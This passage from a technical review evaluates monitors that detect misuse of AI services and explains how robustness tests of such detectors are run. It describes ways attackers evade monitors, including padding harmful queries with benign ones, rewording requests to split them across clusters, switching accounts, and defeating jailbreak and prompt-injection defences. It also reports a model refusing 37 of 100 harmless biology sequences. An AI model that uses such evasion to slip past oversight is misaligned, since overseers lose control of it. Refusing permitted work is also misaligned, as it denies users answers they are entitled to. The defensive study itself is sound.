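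With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this memory raised the AUC from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. The AUC is the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An AUC of 0.86 may still be too low for a service that can tolerate few false alarms. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the monitor would catch about 21% of attackers while flagging 1% of honest users. At an AUC of 0.71, it would catch about 6%.

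An attacker can still hide by mixing in many harmless questions. The paper reports that this raises false positives for every classifier tested. The service has to flag more honest users to catch the same share of attackers, as happens when an image attack spaces its queries more widely.

The test simulated honest users with pieces of exam-style questions on hazardous subjects that models answer without refusing. Real customers ask about more varied things, so most of them should be easier to tell apart from attackers, but the test did not measure the effect of long histories of rephrasing and follow-up.

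Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, track what the model has produced for a user, and ignore how suspicious the prompts sound. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model marks which components appear in the assistant's output, giving a row of zeros and ones, v. The account's inventory after n sessions is

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ,

so a component stays on record once any session has produced it. The monitor flags the account when the inventory covers a set share of the list for any attack.

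They tested three detectors on 336 scenarios and reported the share of attacks each detector found and the share of its flags that were correct, but they did not report false-positive rates. The percentages exactly fit a test with 168 attacks and 168 benign scenarios, which would give the following counts.

| Detector | Attacks found | Benign scenarios flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
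| Judges each session alone | 75 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Keeps the 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 3.6% |

Magnet found 51 more attacks than the detector without memory and raised three more false alarms. That is a good trade-off in this test, but its false-alarm rate of 3.6% is high for a real service. If one account in 10,000 were misused, the service would flag about 480 honest accounts for every real attacker it flagged. The test had so few scenarios that the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 7.6%.

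Some of the benign data came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and the rest came from failed attempts to carry out the attacks. Some of the six false alarms may therefore have flagged would-be attackers, whom a service would want to know about.

An inventory whose entries never expire also grows for honest users. Over a year, a freelance web developer might ask for a login form, an email template and hosting instructions, all of which could count towards phishing. Isak and Dressman added benign sessions to attackers' histories and found little effect on detection. They did not report how the false-positive rate changes as honest accounts get older. That change could matter as much here as the size of the query store does for Blacklight. They also assume that the attacker uses one account and does not adapt.

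### Linking accounts

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that identity and payment checks make it harder to switch accounts, much as Chen and colleagues argued for image services. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can open any number of accounts, so its monitor compares requests across all users, as Blacklight does.

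An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request and its context into a list of numbers and assigns it to a cluster of similar earlier requests. If the new request is suspicious enough, or its cluster contains enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the cluster's most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one. Similarity only determines which requests the model reads together, so a thousand students asking about the same homework shouldn't cause an alarm by themselves.

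The researchers hid attacks among public records of coding agents and web assistants. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the monitor with shared memory caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while refusing something in 1.47% of benign conversations. A monitor without shared memory caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. Catching 85% of campaigns required a false-positive rate of 4.30% with shared memory and 9.01% without it.

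More benign traffic made the trade-off worse. With only ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the monitor detected up to 87.2% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of about 3%. A real service would have far more than 100 benign conversations for every harmful one.

A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. These figures overstate protection because the attacker could continue from another account. Counting an image attack as caught if a detector flags it at least once overstates protection in the same way.

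Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that rewording could scatter an attack over several clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The designers changed the monitor to address both problems.

This is the most thorough adaptive test of a monitor that shares memory across accounts, but the paper gives no false-positive rate for it. The curves of detection against false alarms come from a different attack, built to evade monitors that see one conversation at a time and not adapted to the shared-memory monitor.

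### Refusals, restrictions and suspensions

A user who is wrongly refused loses one answer and can try rewording the question. But rewording can look suspicious. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that their monitor also caught jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, because attackers try variants of the same prompt across sessions. An honest user who keeps rewording a refused question might produce a similar pattern.

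A service can also respond to an alarm by checking more carefully. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first check passed on about 5.5% of real traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%. More than 99% of the first alarms therefore led only to extra computation.

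Suspending accounts requires a much lower false-positive rate than the cross-account monitor's 1.47%. At that rate, if a service suspended accounts at the first alarm and alarms were independent, more than half of honest users would lose their accounts within 50 conversations.

In practice, alarms are unlikely to be independent, because some people's legitimate work resembles misuse. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained to block chemical-weapons information increased false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Models' own refusals can show the same problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to screen 100 harmless biological sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the stand-ins.

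Heavy users are also at greater risk of being wrongly flagged. *Let Them Steal* (2026) presents a monitor for a different kind of misuse, copying a model by querying it. The monitor's suspicion score builds up over a session. In simulations, students preparing for an exam came closest of the honest users to the threshold of 0.6, with a 95th-percentile score of 0.57. None of these studies follows a wrongly flagged customer through a suspension or an appeal.

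### Judging one exchange on real traffic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers classify a request and the model's answer without using the account's history. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. They are a useful comparison with account monitoring because Anthropic measured them on real traffic and paid people to attack them.

In the 2025 study, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, and no submitted attack got answers to all ten forbidden questions. That version refused about 44% of real traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, but the people in the first test never attacked it. The strong result against human attackers and the small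 increase in refusals therefore come from different versions.

Cunningham and colleagues measured both for the same systems. Attackers had to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counts as a success in the table if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Successes in attempts | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
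| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system flagged 0.05% of queries in real traffic. That figure includes correct flags, so it is an upper bound on the false-positive rate. People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the system and could change their approach after each refusal, so the test is much better evidence of robustness than a replay of old attacks.

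The table still doesn't give a reliable trade-off curve. The systems protected different models, and successes were so rare that chance could explain the differences. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, the last would do at least this well about 15% of the time. The success rate per attempt is also a poor guide to how many harmful goals a persistent attacker would eventually achieve.

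The test also didn't cover misuse spread over separate conversations or accounts, which a classifier of single exchanges can't connect. Some monitors can, but no published study seems to measure both detection and false alarms on the same version of such a monitor against an attacker who adjusts to it. The detection rates reported for these monitors are therefore best treated as upper limits.

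## How to measure the trade-off

Before choosing a detection threshold, a service needs to know how many correct answers its customers will get at each setting and how many images will withstand an attack. Call the threshold t, and write C(t) for the clean accuracy at that threshold. Robust accuracy also depends on the attack, so write R(t, a) for its value against attack a. The attacker chooses a after the service has set t, so the service can count only on

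R*(t) = the lowest R(t, a) over all attacks a within a stated budget.

The trade-off curve consists of the pairs (C(t), R*(t)). An attack here means a complete strategy, so running one method and then trying another on the images where the first failed counts as a single attack if the budget covers both. If each method alone succeeds on half the images, the two together could succeed on anywhere from half to all of them.

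### Which way the errors run

A tester can run only some of the possible attacks, and those left out might lower robust accuracy further. Apart from sampling error, the lowest robust accuracy measured in a test is therefore an upper bound on R*(t). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the result of an adaptive attack in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that an experiment cannot prove a defence robust and can only fail to prove it broken.

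Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that we should trust a defence only after testing it against an optimal attacker. No experiment on a real detector can meet that standard, because nobody knows the optimal attack. However, stronger attacks bring the estimate closer to R*(t).

Measuring clean accuracy doesn't involve a search for the worst case. The error comes from the choice of benign queries and can run either way. Unrelated test photographs make a detector look cheaper than it would be for a service that receives video. A test full of camera stills makes it look too expensive for a service that rarely receives them. A tester can reduce this problem by reporting a false-positive rate for each kind of traffic. A service can then calculate its own overall rate,

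f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

where each w is the share of one kind of query in its traffic and each f is the detector's false-positive rate on that kind.

### Tuning the attack at every threshold

An attack that works well at one threshold may work poorly at another. The next table uses invented figures to show what happens when a tester ignores this. The model labels 92% of images correctly, and the service rejects flagged queries. The tester runs an attack with its published settings, then with the settings that work best at the low threshold, and finally with new settings for each threshold.

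| Threshold | False-positive rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, published settings | Robust accuracy, tuned once | Robust accuracy, retuned each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2% | 91.8% | 92% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Middle | 1% | 91.1% | 92% | 46% | 18.4% |
| High | 5% | 87.4% | 92% | 82.8% | 32.2% |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points. Under an attack with published settings, robust accuracy doesn't seem to improve. Under an attack tuned once, it seems to rise by 73.6 points, more than three times the 23-point gain measured when the tester retunes the attack. The attack tuned once measures robust accuracy correctly at the low threshold but greatly overestimates it as the threshold rises. Based on this result, a service that wanted 80% robust accuracy would choose the high threshold but get only 32%.

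Feng and colleagues' OARS attack avoids much of this problem by adjusting its own spacing, but a large change in the threshold could put the best spacing outside the range it searches.

Measuring a full trade-off curve takes many queries because the attacks must be retuned at each threshold. With six attacks, 100 images and a limit of 100,000 queries per image, one threshold can take 60 million queries. This may be part of the reason few papers report a curve.

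To compare two detectors, a tester should first set both to the same false-positive rate on the same traffic. Otherwise, one may look more robust only because it flags more of everything, including legitimate customers. Tramèr and colleagues followed this rule when they re-tested a stateless defence that uses a separate detector for each class. The designers' own adaptive attack had reduced its robust accuracy to 30%, and a better attack reduced it to 11%. Both tests used a false-positive rate of 5%, so the whole difference came from the attack.

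### A procedure for testing a stateful detector

Ali and colleagues recommend measuring a stateful detector's false alarms, trying several limits on the change to the image, allowing restarts and including an attack designed for that detector. A full test would combine their advice with the general checklist and correct the faults of earlier experiments:

1. State what the attacker wants, knows and can spend. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* tells testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The budget should cover queries, accounts, days and the allowed change to the image. It should also cover computing on the attacker's own machine, because Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, report that some attacks could achieve notably higher success rates when a test takes their running time into account.
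2. Fill the query store with benign traffic before the attack starts, to the size it would have in a working service. Ali and colleagues, for example, gave GWAD a full history from the start.
3. Send benign queries in the order in which customers would send them, with exact repeats, near-repeats and bursts. Measure clean accuracy with and without an attack under way, since a detector that learns may flag more customers when nobody is attacking.
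4. Set the threshold to give the chosen false-positive rate on this traffic, and only then run the attacks.
5. Run each attack without the detector as well. If it fails on the bare model, its failure against the detector means little. The checklist also recommends increasing the allowed change until attacks succeed on every image. If they never do, the attack program probably has a fault.
6. Tune the attack at each threshold on images that play no part in the final measurement.
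7. Let the attack continue after a rejection, or from a new account after a ban, until it succeeds or uses up its budget.
8. Restart failed attacks from new random points, and empty the store as often as the service would. Count an image as lost once any run succeeds, because a low success rate per run can add up over many restarts. According to Ali and colleagues, the designers of QPA, GWAD and AdvQDet had not tested restarts.
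9. Report queries, flagged queries and accounts per success. To include the cost of failures, divide the totals from all runs by the number of successes.

### What a flagged query costs the attacker

A simple count of queries treats them all as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for systems that screen out forbidden content. Uploading a harmless picture costs a user almost nothing, but a picture that the filter blocks can lead to a suspended account. They measure an attack by

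cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ the basic cost of each, Q_flagged the number that the filter flags and c_flagged the extra cost of a flag. "Flagged" here means that the classifier itself labels the image as forbidden, whether or not it resembles an earlier query.

Standard attacks trigger many such flags. In tests on ImageNet, where the image's original label stood in for the forbidden one, the classifier flagged 50% to 84% of their queries. Debenedetti and colleagues then designed versions that trigger fewer flags by sending a larger number of harmless-looking queries, and tried one on a commercial filter for sexual images.

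| Attack on the commercial filter | Queries | Flagged queries | Accounts, at seven flags each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, original version | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| RayS, version that avoids flags | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The limit of seven comes from Meta's published rules, which bar an account from posting for a day after seven violations. The second version uses 38% more queries than the first but about half as many accounts.

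For other attacks, the ranking depends on how much a flagged query costs relative to an ordinary one. On ImageNet, modifying HopSkipJump to avoid flags reduced its flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but added roughly 1.1 million other queries. The change saves money only if a flagged query costs at least about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's rules that the ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the change could save or lose money. They recommend reporting both counts so that readers can apply their own prices. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts the attack itself to the ratio.

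Debenedetti and colleagues did not consider stateful detectors, though they say their measure could be extended to them. A service that has both a content filter and a stateful detector can flag a query for its content or for its similarity to an earlier one, so a test should count these flags separately. Avoiding one kind of flag may trigger the other. The flag-avoiding attacks approach the border between two labels from the harmless side in many small steps, and a similarity detector is designed to flag closely spaced queries. The combination might therefore be harder to attack than separate tests of the filter and the detector would suggest.

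### How many queries and images a test needs

If a detector flags each benign query independently with probability f, the chance of no alarms in n queries is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. A test with no alarms in 3,000 benign queries therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the false-positive rate is below about 0.1%. A service that bans accounts at the first alarm may need a rate of 0.001% to protect a customer who sends 1,000 queries, and confirming that rate at the same confidence takes about 300,000 benign queries without an alarm.

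Estimating a rate takes more queries than showing that it is low. To estimate f to within a fraction r of its value at 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × (1 − f) / (r²f)

queries. For a rate of 0.2% and an error of one tenth, n is about 190,000. For a rate of 0.001%, it is about 38 million.

Bursts and repeats raise the number of benign queries needed because alarms on similar images tend to occur together. If benign queries come in groups of m, and the correlation between alarms in the same group is ρ, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many queries. With clips of 50 stills and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 25.5, so the 190,000 queries become about 4.9 million. Adding more clips helps much more than adding more stills from the same clips.

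Tests of attacks can use fewer images, since success rates are seldom so close to zero. Sampling error alone can shift a measured success rate by up to about ten percentage points in either direction with 100 images, and by about three points with 1,000. If an attack fails on all 100 images, this shows that its success rate is below about 3%, but a different attack may do much better.

Choosing the best of several attacks after seeing the results makes a detector look weaker against them than it is, which is the opposite of the usual error. Suppose six attacks all have a true success rate of 50%, and a tester runs each on a separate set of 100 images. The highest measured success rate will be about 56% on average, purely by luck. Running the chosen attack again on new images removes the error.

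### Adaptive testing before and after it became normal

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no proposed defences against adversarial examples had undergone an adaptive test in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. But many of these tests were weak, because designers often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it for the new one. Designers of stateful detectors later reused the OARS attack in much the same way.

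Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal no-free-lunch theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it, so resistance to a known attack is only a basic check. AutoAttack, then the leading automatic tool, only partly succeeded against two defences that the team broke completely by hand, and it could not run directly on many defences that detect attacks.

Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of language models. They attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original tests had found success rates near zero for the majority. These defences are not stateful detectors, so the result is evidence about how researchers test defences, not about the value of memory.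 Still, some of the twelve were filters that faced a similar trade-off. Many successful attacks looked so harmless that the filters could not have caught them without flagging many more honest inputs.

The study also compared automated search with human attackers on a selected set of cases. The search succeeded on 69% of the cases, while the more than 500 participants in a public competition collectively succeeded on all of them. The effort was not equal, but the result suggests that a test should not rely on automated adaptive attacks alone.

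Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A stateful detector is largely meant to make attacks take more effort, so a test of one must also report how much effort the attack took.

### Attackers who do not optimise

Some researchers doubt that the worst case matters much in practice. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined web pages that had left a security company's phishing detector uncertain, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike the detector's training data, and in a small sample of the rest they found tricks known for decades.

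*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders usually cannot query. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query-based attacks work less well on commercial cloud services than research papers claim, because of common mistakes in how researchers test them. Debenedetti and colleagues likewise found the commercial filter much harder to fool than research models. They suspect this is because the filter accepts only ordinary image files, whose whole-number pixel values prevent an attacker from making very fine adjustments.

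The evidence about real attackers is weaker than it first appears. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed, and a successful adversarial example may look like any other image. The phishing study covered only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any page the detector confidently accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

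Their economic argument is stronger. Attackers prefer the cheapest method that works, so a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers is valuable if most attackers are poorly informed. Nasr and colleagues agree that imperfect detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attacks. If 95% of attackers in the invented example use the published settings and 5% retune, average robust accuracy at the middle threshold is 88.3%, compared with 18.4% in the worst case.

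A service can rely on that average only while the mix of attackers stays the same, and the detector gives attackers a reason to change their methods. Those who fail with the published settings can look for a better attack, and many others can reuse what one person develops. Feng and colleagues, for example, released the code for their attacks.

A test can report the attack success rate as a function of how much the attacker spends on queries, accounts and, ideally, working time. The service can then compare that spending with what a successful attack would be worth to somebody. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. The winners may have saved queries by taking more time.

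Of 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

A fixed attack gives one point on this curve of success rate against effort. That point is the success rate of an attacker who runs existing code unchanged, and it puts no upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who spends a week on the problem.

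### When to stop looking for a stronger attack

A tester can stop early if the detector is clearly inadequate. Suppose a service needs a robust accuracy of at least 50% to justify the detector's false alarms. If one attack within the budget leaves only 30%, and sampling error cannot explain the gap, the detector has failed, because stronger attacks could only lower the figure. A result above 50% against one attack doesn't show that the detector is adequate, because a stronger attack might still bring accuracy below 50%.

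A mathematical proof can sometimes set a lower limit on R*(t). If the classifier provably keeps its correct label for every change to an image within ε, no number of queries will produce an adversarial example of that image. The share of such images is a lower limit, unless the service itself returns wrong labels. But the classifier provides this protection with or without the detector.

Above that limit, deciding when to stop is a matter of judgement. Tramèr and colleagues give two reasons why they stopped attacking the defence whose robust accuracy they had reduced to 11%. Both the defence and their attacks were simple, which made a hidden mistake less likely. More computation also hardly helped, since using twice as many steps and ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They still invited readers to try to lower it further.

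When extra effort stops improving an attack, the tester has learned only that attack's limits. For example, restarting OARS Square against AdvQDet did not show that DazzlePatch would succeed. A tester should therefore keep testing until attacks that work in different ways have all stopped improving, and should be able to explain why each one fails.

Unexplained results deserve particular attention. For another defence, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that two versions of the designers' attack had success rates of 8.5% and 32%, although the rates for such versions usually differ by only a few percentage points. They inspected the code and found that it left out a standard step. A new attack then reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without triggering its detector.

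Outside testers may find weaknesses that the designers missed. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to try breaking their own defence by hand, then release the code and give others an easy way to attack it. Publishing the failed attacks as well, with their settings and budgets, would save the next tester from repeating them.
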